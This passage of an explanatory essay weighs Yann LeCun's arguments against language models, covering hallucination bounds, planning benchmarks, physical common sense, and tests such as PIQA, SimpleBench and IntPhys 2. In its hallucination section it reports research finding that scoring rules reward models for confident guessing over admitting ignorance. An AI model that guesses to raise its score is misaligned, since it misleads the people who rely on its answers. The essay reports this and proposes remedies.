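A model is calibrated in this sense if the pieces of information it produces with a given probability appear in natural text with that same probability, on average. For a million documents, a million possible falsehoods per fact and a share of one half, a perfectly calibrated model would hallucinate at least 49% of the time. The bound also requires that no unseen fact be much more probable than the others. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version without this last requirement no longer guarantees any hallucination once the training set is large enough compared with the number of possible unseen statements.

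The theorem supports LeCun's argument less than the paper's title suggests. It applies to any calibrated model, whatever its architecture, so a system that composed the whole text at once would have the same problem. It also does not imply that models must get arithmetic wrong, or that they must invent references to books and articles, since most publications are mentioned more than once. Kalai and Vempala say explicitly that hallucination is not inevitable. A model that only repeated facts from its training data would never state a falsehood. It would be badly calibrated, because it would never write the new facts that make up half of natural text, and the miscalibration term in the bound would cancel the first term.

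Declining to answer is a more useful way to avoid hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues, describes a trivial system that looks up some questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, and an autoregressive model could behave the same way. Internet text gives a model few examples of admitting ignorance to learn from, because people seldom publish a page to say that they don't know something.

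Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often makes matters worse, because most tests give no points for "I don't know" and do not penalise wrong answers. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 attempts, and so it scores higher than one that admits ignorance. They propose taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score is then

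$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing pays only for a model that is more than 90% sure. The model still has to know how sure it is, and a cautious model will leave more questions unanswered. But LeCun's claim that such models cannot be made factual is false as a statement of principle, since a model can be factual about whatever it chooses to answer.

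### When next-token training teaches the wrong thing

Even if a network could solve a problem, next-token training may fail to teach it how. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, 2024) gives a very simple example. A map has a central point with several arms leading away from it. The model receives a shuffled list of the map's connections, along with the centre and the end of one arm, and has to write the path between those two points.

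The only hard decision is the first step, when the model has to choose the right arm. After that, each point leads to just one other point. In training, the model always predicts the next point after a correct piece of the path, so it can get every later point right by looking up the previous one in the list, without using the destination. Once it has learned this shortcut, it learns nothing more from the later points, and the first step alone provides too little training signal for it to learn to plan. When it has to write the whole path by itself, it picks an arm at random.

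With five arms and four steps, such a model would get 20% of first steps and all later steps right, or 80% of tokens on average. With an error rate of 20%, LeCun's formula predicts that 41% of complete paths will be right. The true figure is 20%, because errors occur only at the first step and don't accumulate. A program that checked the path and let the model try again would hide the problem without giving the model any ability to look ahead.

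Bachmann and Nagarajan observed the failure in transformers that they trained from scratch, in a fine-tuned version of GPT-2 and in Mamba, which has a different design. But the small transformers learned the task when they had to write the path backwards, because each step is easy when there is only one way back from the end of an arm to the centre. Training the model to predict the whole path without seeing the correct earlier points also helped in some cases.

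This is the best evidence that next-token training itself, and not just a lack of data or size, can prevent a model from learning to plan. But the obstacle is narrow, because an autoregressive model could write the reversed path as a chain of thought before giving the path in the required order. Reinforcement learning could in principle help too, since it would reward the model for complete paths and so for choosing the right arm.

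### Can language models plan?

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* lists planning among the problems that a transformer cannot solve perfectly if it answers immediately. The general planning problem is to decide whether any sequence of permitted actions leads from a starting situation to a goal. Unlike the result for the five cups, this result does not depend on an unproved conjecture. But unless most computer scientists are wrong about a basic question in their field, no efficient method can solve the general problem. That includes a chain of thought of polynomial length and the optimisation that LeCun proposes. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that language models plan worse than other systems do.

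Particular planning problems can be much easier. In Blocksworld, a standard test, the planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Finding the shortest plan is hard in general, but the planner can always succeed by moving every block to the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up, which moves no block more than twice. If a language model fails at this, the theorems above do not explain why.

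Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues built a set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and GPT-4 solved about a third of them. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati reported that the best ordinary model, the largest version of Llama 3.1, solved 62.6%, while OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8%.

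A disguised version of the problems replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words but keeps the rules the same. A planning program ignores the names and does equally well on both versions. The ordinary models solved at most about 5% of the disguised problems, which suggests that they had relied on familiar descriptions of stacking blocks. The o1-preview model solved 52.8%, too many to explain by memory of the familiar version, but the drop from 97.8% on that version shows that the wording still mattered a great deal.

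The model did much worse on longer problems, solving about 24% of those whose shortest plan had at least 20 steps. It identified only 27% of a set of impossible problems as impossible. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all the standard problems in a fraction of a second each, at almost no cost.

A year later the gap had narrowed. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on new problems in several domains from an international planning competition. The models had to write complete plans without tools, and a program checked every plan. GPT-5 solved about as many problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planner, while the other two solved fewer. All three did worse when the researchers disguised the names in the problems, though the drop was smaller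 than in earlier studies of other models.

LeCun's statement that language models "certainly can't plan" is hard to reconcile with these results. DeepSeek-R1's result matters most for the question of principle, even though GPT-5 did better, because DeepSeek has published the model's design, which shows that it writes one token at a time. LeCun's complaint about efficiency is better supported. In the interview, he described generating many candidate answers and choosing the best as "incredibly wasteful", and a large language model does use far more computation on a Blocksworld problem than a conventional planner needs. But a conventional planner requires someone to state the actions and the goal in a formal language first, and a language model often doesn't.

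## Could a model learn from text that an object moves with its table?

LeCun's table example concerns what text contains rather than what a network can compute, and it is the easiest of his claims to test. In January 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, Fridman asked him how far machines could get by learning to fill in the missing parts of their input. LeCun answered that training on video could give machines some physical common sense, but that text holds only a tiny amount of what we need to know about the world. His example of what text leaves out was that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and he said that even "GPT 5000" is "never gonna learn about this".

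LeCun compared learning from text to Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing down facts one at a time. He thought this was basically hopeless, but Fridman suggested that ten million such facts might at least give a machine a head start. LeCun replied that animals learn the physics of objects without being told anything. He ranked basic physics first among the problems to solve, and whatever separates humans from other animals 634th.

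LeCun argues that no text contains the fact that the object moves with its table, and that a model trained on text can learn only what its text contains, so it will never learn that fact. This is valid only if "contains" means the same thing both times. LeCun starts by saying that no text explains the fact and ends by saying that the information is "just not present in any text". The second claim is much stronger, because a text can carry information that it never explains.

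Even the weaker claim is doubtful. Physics textbooks often ask how fast a truck can accelerate before a crate on its flat bed starts to slide. Friction pulls the crate along with the truck as long as the acceleration a satisfies

$$a\le\mu_s\,g$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ_s measures how well the two surfaces grip each other. With μ_s at 0.4, the limit is about 3.9 metres per second squared, far more than a gentle push gives a table. The same formula covers the exceptions to LeCun's rule, such as the trick in which a performer whips away a tablecloth and leaves the plates behind.

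### Two broader versions

In August 2022, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning made a more general argument in "AI and the Limits of Language", an essay in the magazine Noema. They held that most human knowledge, and all animal knowledge, is not linguistic, and that sentences work because speaker and listener already share a great deal of unspoken knowledge. They concluded that a system trained on language alone would have only a shallow understanding, even if its training lasted until the heat death of the universe. The Decoder's *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI* describes the limits LeCun sees as "not technical", so better engineering would not remove them. Shallow understanding is hard to measure, though, so the essay's conclusion is much harder to refute than the claim about the table.

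Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, had made a related argument in 2020. They define meaning as the relation between an expression's form and something outside language that the speaker wants to communicate, and argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn it. In their thought experiment, a clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. When the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

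Bender and Koller gave a version of the bear message to GPT-2, whose replies were useless. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". It could not, and they argued that no pure language model could. This clear prediction failed almost at once. In May 2020, before Bender and Koller had presented their paper at a conference, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions in a test right, and 80% of the three-digit ones, after seeing some worked examples in the prompt. They searched the training data for the three-digit additions and found fewer than 1% of them. Bender and Koller can still deny that GPT-3 knows what "three" means, since their definition requires a link to something outside the text. But then a model's answers, right or wrong, are not evidence of whether it has learned meaning.

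### Facts that writers take for granted

Most of the sums GPT-3 got right were apparently not in its training data, at least in the forms the researchers searched for. But the data did contain many other sums, which together imply the answers. Similarly, the sentences in a model's training data could together imply that an object moves with its table, even if none of them states it.

Writers seldom mention that a teapot travels with its trolley, but they rely on it. A novelist may write that a maid wheeled the tea trolley from the kitchen into the garden and poured a cup for each guest. The second half makes sense only if the teapot is now in the garden. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of such passages continue with the teapot in the garden and 5% with it still in the kitchen.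 A model that gives each possibility 50% has an average loss of one bit per passage, while a model that has learned the true proportions has an average loss of about 0.29 bits. Training therefore rewards a model for learning that the teapot moves with the trolley. The same incentive applies to objects carried on trays, on ships, in suitcases and in the beds of trucks, and a network that represents the common rule can predict all of these cases better than one that has to learn each separately.

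LeCun himself gave an example of this in the same interview. If someone removes the animals' names from a sentence about one animal chasing another in the savannah, a reader can make sensible guesses because there is an "underlying reality" to refer to. Lions attack bigger animals than cheetahs do, so the choice of hunter affects the choice of prey. LeCun complained that the models of the time filled in each blank independently. An autoregressive model does not have this problem, because it predicts the prey after reading the name of the hunter. It could learn the pattern from thousands of stories about hunts, even if none of them compared lions with cheetahs.

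The best-known experiment on implied information uses the board game Othello. A player must place each disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small GPT model on game records. As *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) explains, these records were only lists of moves such as C3 and D4, with no description of the board or of the discs and their changing colours. Yet the model had to take all of this into account to continue a game legally.

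*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the possibility that the model memorised the games, because Li and colleagues also trained it on games with a quarter of the possible game tree missing. When they tested it on ordinary games, 99.98% of its moves were legal. They could also read the state of the board from the network's internal numbers, and when they altered those numbers, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board.

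The Othello result refutes the general principle that a model can learn only what is explicit in its text, but it doesn't prove that ordinary text implies enough about tables. An Othello record lists every move, and the moves determine the position, whereas human writing leaves out most of what happens and favours the unusual. Newspapers report the truck that shed its load but not the thousands that arrived with theirs, so a model that merely counted reports might conclude that loads usually fall off.

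xcorr's *Does GPT-4 have common sense?*, a blog post from March 2023, makes this case well. Basic facts about tools and common objects often go unsaid online, so a model may never pick them up. When the blogger asked GPT-4 whether he could eat soup with a fork, it suggested scooping up the soup with the fork, or wrapping foil around the prongs to make a spoon. (A reader objected that both would help a little.) He then gave GPT-4 the names of three objects at a time and asked which was least like the others. It agreed with the majority of people 63% of the time, when guessing would give 33% and the best attainable score was about 92%. Given an anchor, a banana peel and a recorder, it chose the anchor because it was heavy, while people chose the banana peel.

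So GPT-4 had not learned everything that people take for granted about objects. But the people in that study had judged pictures, and the correct answer was defined as the one most of them chose. A model can group objects oddly and still predict correctly what happens to a cup when somebody moves the table.

### What the models answered

Good records of how this famous prediction turned out are surprisingly hard to find. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) lists it among the forecasts by sceptics that soon failed. He writes that GPT-4 "obviously does it with ease a year later", but quotes neither a question nor an answer. He is very plausibly right, but he was a former OpenAI employee arguing that AI progress would be fast, and he does not report how often GPT-4 succeeded or whether earlier models could do the same.

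Similar questions are better documented. In *My Bet*, a June 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 questions that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had used to show the weaknesses of GPT-2 and the first GPT-3. He also tried a variation of each question, to check that OpenAI had not added Marcus's examples by hand. When asked how to get a dining table through a doorway that is too narrow for it, the first GPT-3 had suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw, while the newer version suggested removing the table's legs. By Alexander's count, the newer version correctly answered between five and seven of nine questions that GPT-2 had failed, and four and a half of six that the first GPT-3 had failed.

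One of the failures comes close to LeCun's example. Marcus gave GPT-3 a prompt about someone who left their keys in a pub and went home, ending with "My keys are now". GPT-3 put them in the writer's purse. When Alexander rephrased the prompt as a direct question about keys left on a table in a bar, the model answered that they were on the table in the bar. The purse was a reasonable continuation of the original prompt, since people who say where their keys are "now" have often moved them. A model trained to continue text may have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it because the prompt looks like the start of a different kind of text. The trials were informal, and Alexander graded them himself.

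An even closer example is a puzzle in *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* that GPT-4 answered correctly. Someone puts an ice cube in a glass of water, puts the glass in a black box and carries the box to the living room. They take out the glass, pour its contents on the floor, put the glass back in the box and take the box to the kitchen. GPT-4 answered that the ice cube was on the living-room floor, and that in twenty minutes it would probably have melted there. The model had to infer that the ice moved with the glass, that the glass moved with the box, and that the ice stopped moving with either once it was on the floor. The puzzle includes none of these facts, and its elaborate story makes simple recall unlikely.

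Models did badly on other variants. In 2024, Freethink published a multiple-choice question in which a man puts a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a plate, then spins the plate upside down several times to inspect its underside. He then counts the vegetables still on top, excluding any fruit. The answer is zero, because everything has fallen off. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally answered one or two, as if the question tested only whether a tomato is a fruit.

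This failure hardly supports LeCun's claim. Both models had learned from images as well as text, so a lack of images does not explain it. They very likely could have said what happens to a carrot on an overturned plate if asked only that. The puzzle surrounds the relevant fact with distractions, including the man's single arm and the plate's non-stick surface, and the models failed to apply it. LeCun's claim was about whether a model can learn such a fact from text, not whether it applies the fact when it matters.

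### The gear puzzle

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, LeCun proposed another physical test. He described a row of gears, each meshing with the next, and asked which way one gear turns if another turns clockwise. People soon posted correct answers from GPT-4, and LeCun replied with a harder version. He placed seven gears in a circle, each meshing with both neighbours, and asked which way gear 7 would turn if someone tried to turn gear 3 clockwise.

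Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so two gears turn the same way if an even number of steps separates them. Gear 7 is four steps from gear 3 in one direction around the circle, which would make it turn clockwise, and three steps in the other, which would make it turn anticlockwise. It can't do both, so the gears lock. The same happens in any ring with an odd number of gears.

When one user asked GPT-4 the second question directly, it missed this. It found the answer after the user told it to reason carefully, step by step, and added that the question came from Yann LeCun, who was very doubtful about the power of AI systems. The request for step-by-step reasoning might have been enough without LeCun's name, though people enjoyed the idea that GPT-4 had tried harder to impress him. Mentioning a sceptic also hints at a trick. The story rests on a few screenshots, which can't separate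 these effects. Someone would have to test each added sentence on its own, and also try a ring of eight gears, where gear 7 does turn clockwise. If the model also said that eight gears would lock, it would be reacting to the hint.

Gear puzzles are a poor test of whether understanding physics requires more than text. *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) found that models that accept images answered questions about gears very accurately, and suggests this is because the problem reduces to a logical diagram and the rule that adjacent gears turn in opposite directions. Many texts state that rule, so a text-only model can solve the puzzle by counting. The seven-gear version tests whether the model checks both routes around the circle. GPT-4's first answer was a mistake in reasoning and isn't evidence that the model lacked a fact about the world.

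### Could the models have had help?

LeCun's exact question is a poor test of today's models because they may have trained on his interview, which includes the answer. This is less likely for the first GPT-4, because OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its pretraining data ended in September 2021, four months before the interview. But OpenAI also reported a small amount of newer data, and the example may have appeared in later training, so contamination remains possible.

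Images are a more serious problem, since LeCun's claim covers only text-only models. OpenAI designed GPT-4 to accept pictures as well as text and did not say what it had learned from them. The difficulty has grown since. *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026) reports a short exploratory study in which GPT-5.1 steered a robot using one still image per action. The model correctly inferred where an object should be after the robot's own forward movement had taken it out of view. In another task it had to knock over a penguin figure. It hit the penguin, reversed to see whether it had fallen, and struck again when it had not. This counts against the idea that language models have no grasp of physical events, though GPT-5.1 had trained on images as well as text. (It had not trained on video, according to the study, and video was what LeCun thought machines needed.)

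The informal GPT-3 trials are more useful here, although the questions were less exact, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text alone. Researchers could still run a proper test on newer text-only models, such as DeepSeek-R1. They would need new questions in which small changes in the situation change the answer. For example, a book on a slowly pushed table moves with it, a marble may roll off, and a lamp hanging above the table stays where it is. If researchers paired each question about an object that moves with one about an object that does not, a model that always answered "it moves" would get half the questions right, but both answers right in none of the pairs.

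Even this test would not show whether the model had inferred the rule or read it in a physics book. That difference matters for LeCun's premise that text lacks the information, but not for his prediction that the model would never learn it. The method used in *PIGLeT* (2021) could help. Because language models might pass tests of physical common sense by picking up surface patterns, the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned certain objects from the pretraining text. One version of their system still predicted what would happen to a mug with 80% accuracy, without having seen the word "mug" in pretraining. It had also learned from a simulated three-dimensional world, so the result is little evidence of what a model can learn from text alone. To apply the method to the table, researchers would remove the passages that state the rule and keep the stories that only rely on it. Sorting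 trillions of words this way would be difficult, and nobody seems to have tried.

LeCun does not seem to have publicly withdrawn the table example or defended it against the later models. In 2026 he told Manyika that he had been surprised by how well a simple form of prediction works for text. His broader view has changed less. Gizmodo quotes a post in which he attributes to language models a "complete lack of understanding of the physical world" and puts them far below the level of a cat. He now often argues from the quantity of data instead. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he estimates that all the text on the internet comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. He compares this with what a small child has seen. The comparison may help explain why models are slow to learn some things about the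 world, but it can't show whether a particular fact is missing from the text.

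## How much physical common sense do later models show?

Results from single questions, such as LeCun's about the table and the gears, are easy to dispute because an answer may depend on the exact wording. Marcus and Davis's *GPT-3, Bloviator* (August 2020) has the same problem. It presents a handful of everyday situations that GPT-3 continued absurdly. In one, someone with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything and drinks it. GPT-3 added, "You are now dead." In another, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. GPT-3 wrote that it kept falling on the floor, then described the founding of a cremation association.

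Marcus and Davis expected defenders of GPT-3 to find wordings that produced correct answers, and gave one themselves. When the prompt opened with a preamble about dangerous and harmless mixtures and offered two answers to choose from, GPT-3 correctly answered that the juice was safe. They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. In their view, GPT-3 had learned how people use words and had inferred nothing about the world.

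By 2022 a newer version of GPT-3 could handle most of these prompts, at least by Scott Alexander's informal count. Later models may have been trained on the prompts and their authors' corrections, so a better test needs many new questions, a fixed way of asking them and human scores for comparison.

### Everyday questions in text

*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) was an early large test of this kind. Each of its roughly 20,000 questions gives a goal and two proposed ways of reaching it. One asks how to separate an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle. The right answer is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and stop squeezing, so that suction lifts the yolk, while the wrong answer is to keep pushing. People got about 95% of the questions right and the best models of 2019 got about 77%, compared with 50% for guessing.

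Bisk and colleagues saw the gap as support for their view that learning about the world from language alone "is limiting". They added that closing it by training a model heavily on similar questions would defeat the purpose, since knowledge should come from interacting with the world.

GPT-3 did not need that kind of training. In 2020 OpenAI reported that it got about 83% right after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Its training data included some of the web pages that PIQA's question writers had used, and it scored about three points lower on the questions without such overlap. Because each question has two choices, a model would score 83% if it could answer about two-thirds of them from what it had learned and guessed on the rest. So GPT-3 had learned a good deal of household physics from text alone, though Marcus and Davis were right that it was unreliable, since it described grape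 juice as deadly that same year.

A more recent test, *Global PIQA* (2025), covers 141 language varieties. More than 350 researchers contributed, and most of the groups wrote their questions entirely by hand. One part has questions with two answer choices, written directly in each language and often about local food, tools or customs. The other part has 103 questions with four answer choices, translated from English, on matters that depend little on culture. In a typical difficulty, the researchers had to drop a question about whether sugar melts or dissolves because at least 25 of the languages use the same verb for both.

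The 2026 edition tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among other models, and some commercial models averaged more than 90% on both parts. The question writers aimed for things that an average native speaker would know, so people should score higher. Model scores vary greatly by language, though. The best openly available model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, answered 88% of the translated questions correctly in European languages and 61% in sub-Saharan African languages. In Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, no model scored more than 33%, where guessing would give 25%.

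The translated questions are about the same objects in every language. A model that answers correctly in English that sugar dissolves in tea presumably fails in Ekpeye because it can't parse the question. A model can therefore score low on a test of physical knowledge because it handles the language poorly.

The results for Lingala, spoken in the two Congos, are closer to what LeCun had in mind. The best model answers 92% of the translated questions correctly but only 72% of those written by Lingala speakers, even though the local questions offer two choices instead of four. *Global PIQA* points out that a whole community may know such things without anyone documenting them on the web. Text mostly lacks this common knowledge, although the difficulty of the locally written questions also varies from language to language.

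SimpleBench tests whether a model applies what it knows when a question's wording suggests a different kind of answer. In one published question, someone puts four ice cubes in a frying pan in the first minute, five in the second, some more in the third and none in the fourth, an average of five a minute while the pan was frying an egg. The model must say how many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The average implies that 11 were added in the third minute, for a total of 20, but the answer is zero because a pan hot enough to fry an egg melts ice.

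Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes the test as 213 questions with six options each, covering space, time and social situations as well as trick questions. Each model answers every question five times. The standard prompt includes the instruction to "always pick the most realistic answer", which is a useful hint on questions that mislead the model into doing arithmetic.

OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, scored 41.7% on SimpleBench, which listed Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 76.4% in November 2025. The introduction to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives scores of 83.7% for people and 81.9% for the best model it names, Claude Fable. *SimpleBench* (2026), a summary of the leaderboard on 8 September 2026 by the software company Tabbit, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, but marks these figures as unverified.

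Even if the scores are correct, they don't establish that the models have overtaken people. The human score comes from nine participants who answered 25 questions each, or 225 answers. Sampling error alone gives it a margin of about five percentage points either way, which is more than the difference between Fable 5.1 and the human average. However, the rise from 42% to above 80% in two years is far too large for sampling error to explain.

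### Impossible events on video

Most of the leading models have also learned from images, so these scores are less relevant to LeCun's claim about text than to his broader claim that such models don't understand the physical world. He prefers to test that understanding with video, and his former laboratory at Meta has published a demanding test of this kind.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from research on infants, who look longer at events that violate their expectations. The test contains 1,416 short computer-generated videos, arranged in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that a brick sometimes blocks. When the brick is there, the ball should hit it and change course, so a video in which it passes straight through is impossible. Without the brick, a sudden change of course is impossible. Each motion is possible in one situation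 and impossible in the other, so a model can't succeed by always judging the same motion impossible. Other sets cover the principles that objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape and move without jumps.

Bordes and colleagues showed models such as Gemini a video and asked whether it was plausible. They tested video-prediction models by measuring how far the predictions were from what happened next, treating a large error as surprise. Two of these models, V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, use the design that LeCun recommends, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA predicts a numerical summary of a hidden part of a video instead of every pixel, and the summary can leave out unpredictable details such as the fluttering of leaves. The table gives scores on this test and on the simpler original IntPhys. Guessing would give 50%.

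| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B (Nvidia) | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |

On the original test, LeCun's design scored far above Gemini. But Cosmos-4B, an autoregressive model that generates video as a series of tokens, came close to V-JEPA 2. On the harder test, no model scored far above any other. Bordes and colleagues reported the best of roughly a dozen runs for most models. On the 1,012 videos of the main set, the best of a dozen runs of guessing would score between 52% and 53%, so several of these scores are hardly distinguishable from chance.

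Even a model that has learned that balls don't pass through bricks can fail here, because it receives only a limited number of frames and may miss the moment of contact. The results date from August 2025, and Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5. They are evidence that models of that period could not reliably detect violations of basic physics, whether they predicted tokens or summaries.

### Inside the networks

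A high score leaves open what the network has learned. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for geography inside Llama 2, a family of text-only models from Meta. They entered the names of tens of thousands of places and recorded the list of internal numbers, h, that the network produced for each. They then searched for fixed weights w and a constant b such that

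$$\text{latitude}\approx w\cdot h+b$$

and did the same for longitude. After fitting the weights on some places, they tested them on others. For the largest model, the formula accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in the positions of places around the world, though far less for places within New York City. They found dates for historical figures and works of art in a similar way.

As with the Othello board, no single text needs to contain the map. Writers mention Lyon together with France, the Rhône and Geneva, and enough such mentions make it possible to work out roughly where it is. The formula shows that the information is in the network, but not that the model uses it to answer questions. Knowing where Lyon is also does not require any knowledge of mechanics.

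Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for mechanics directly. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets until it predicted their future positions very accurately. Isaac Newton explained such orbits with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

To test whether the network had learned anything like this, they gave it a small amount of new data about forces and checked how it extrapolated to other cases. If it had learned to base its predictions on Newton's law, its extrapolations should have followed that law. But when they searched for a formula that fitted its predicted forces, they got a nonsensical one.

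A network can predict a planet's motion accurately over short periods without a law of force. The Earth moves about 107,000 kilometres in an hour. A prediction that it will travel the same distance in the same direction in the next hour ignores gravity, but is wrong by only about 77 kilometres, or less than 0.1% of the distance travelled. Predicting orbits over longer periods requires something better, but a good description of ellipses could be enough. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) draws this distinction between Johannes Kepler's geometric fits, which describe how planets move, and Newton's account of why they move that way. It also reports that the force law did not emerge even in a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, and that the experiment did not establish why.

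The result makes successful prediction weaker evidence that a model knows the underlying law. It does not show that language models are ignorant of Newton's law, which they can learn from textbooks. LeCun's table question can be answered with a rough rule about carried objects, without a law of force.

In a 2025 study in Nature Human Behaviour, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of words with people's. An earlier version appeared as *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023). People had rated about 4,400 words on scales such as how pleasant the thing is, how strongly one experiences it by smell, and how much one uses the hands or feet with it. The researchers asked models from OpenAI and Google for the same ratings. The models agreed well with people on emotion and other non-sensory qualities, less well on the senses, and least well on bodily action. Models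 also trained on images came closer to people on visual qualities.

This is the best evidence here that text is a poorer source for some kinds of knowledge than for others, as LeCun and Browning argued. It does not support their stronger conclusion that such knowledge must stay shallow however long training lasts. The early version suggests that partial access to the senses might be enough for human-like concepts. Ratings are also an indirect measure, since a model can correctly describe what a hammer is for and still use a five-point scale differently from people.

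*The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that a related difference persists in newer systems. Its researchers repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract words, and found that 21 models consistently drew less than people do on bodily, emotional and social experience. But they also found features related to these kinds of experience in the internal numbers of Google's Gemma models, so the models may represent more of this experience than their answers show.

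### From answering questions to acting

Some early failures came when models had to plan physical actions. In *Exploring Failure Cases in Multimodal Reasoning About Physical Dynamics*, Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy (2024) asked models how they would use some cubes, a sphere and a cylinder to get onto a two-metre platform if they could jump only one metre. A small Llama 2 model proposed putting a cube on top of the sphere. When the researchers carried out the models' free-form answers in a simulator, a third of the objects stayed in place for ChatGPT, none for the small Llama 2 and half for LLaVA, which also received a picture of the scene. The models could describe round and flat objects correctly but did not use that knowledge when stacking them.

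The scoring made less sense than the question, because it required a staircase of three objects when a single cube beside the platform seems to be enough, given the numbers in the prompt.

Anyone could check LeCun's table example by asking a model, but he now talks mostly about acting in the physical world. He debated the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, and The Decoder summarised the debate around the time LeCun left Meta in November 2025. LeCun accepted that language models have superhuman knowledge of what is in text, but objected that no robot could clear the dinner table or fill the dishwasher. Brown answered LeCun's general argument by saying that simple training objectives can produce complex abilities, as evolution did, and pointed to Olympiad mathematics problems that models had solved but not seen in training.

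LeCun's other comparisons also concern skill. According to Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble*, he often says that AI systems "still lack the general common sense of a cat" and often contrasts them with a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice.

These claims vary widely in how testable they are. The dishwasher is a good test once someone specifies an unfamiliar kitchen, no human operator and a success rate. The driving claim is also testable, but it is about how little practice a learner needs, so self-driving cars trained on enormous amounts of driving don't answer it, and most of them are not language models anyway. A fair test would also count the teenager's sixteen or seventeen years of seeing and moving before the first lesson. The cat comparison has no clear result until LeCun says which of a cat's abilities he means,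 because language models already do many things that cats can't, such as answering the questions in PIQA.

He explains why models lack such skills by again comparing text with what a small child has seen. According to The Decoder, he told Brown that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so a four-year-old has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the largest language models train on. These figures are inconsistent. A child awake for 11 hours a day has had about 16,000 waking hours by the age of four, which at 20 megabytes a second makes about 10¹⁵ bytes. A rate of two megabytes a second would give the total he quoted.

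A bigger problem than the factor of ten is that if the child and the model have received about the same quantity of data, quantity can't explain the difference between them, so the argument has to rest on the kind of data. Bytes are also a crude measure of what there is to learn, since an hour spent looking at a blank wall counts as much as an hour spent watching a juggler. Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data, yet they learn that a cup moves with its tray. They learn it by handling things, which fits LeCun's emphasis on action but not his argument from the number of bytes.

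LeCun also made a more technical argument to Brown. He said that predicting tokens works for text because a dictionary is finite, whereas a video can continue in infinitely many ways and nobody can list them with their probabilities. That is a good reason not to predict every pixel, but developers can divide continuous quantities into steps. Google did this in 2023 with a robot controller called RT-2. It divided each dimension of an arm's movement into 256 steps and trained a vision-language model to write the step numbers as tokens. Some later controllers generate smooth movements directly instead, which suggests that the problem LeCun identified is a real inconvenience, though it doesn't make token prediction impossible.

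LeCun's public statements in 2026 are not entirely consistent. He told Wired that language models will become more useful for writing code but are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. At the VivaTech conference on 17 June, however, he allowed that better language models could be one path forward, but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). In July, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) again reported his reasons for considering them a dead end.

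LeCun founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) after leaving Meta, and the company has raised $1.03 billion to build his alternative to autoregressive language models. It promises systems that understand the real world, remember, reason and plan. Observer lists industrial control, robotics and health care among the intended uses. In March 2026, The News International reported that LeCun had given no definite date for a first model.

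### What the robots can do

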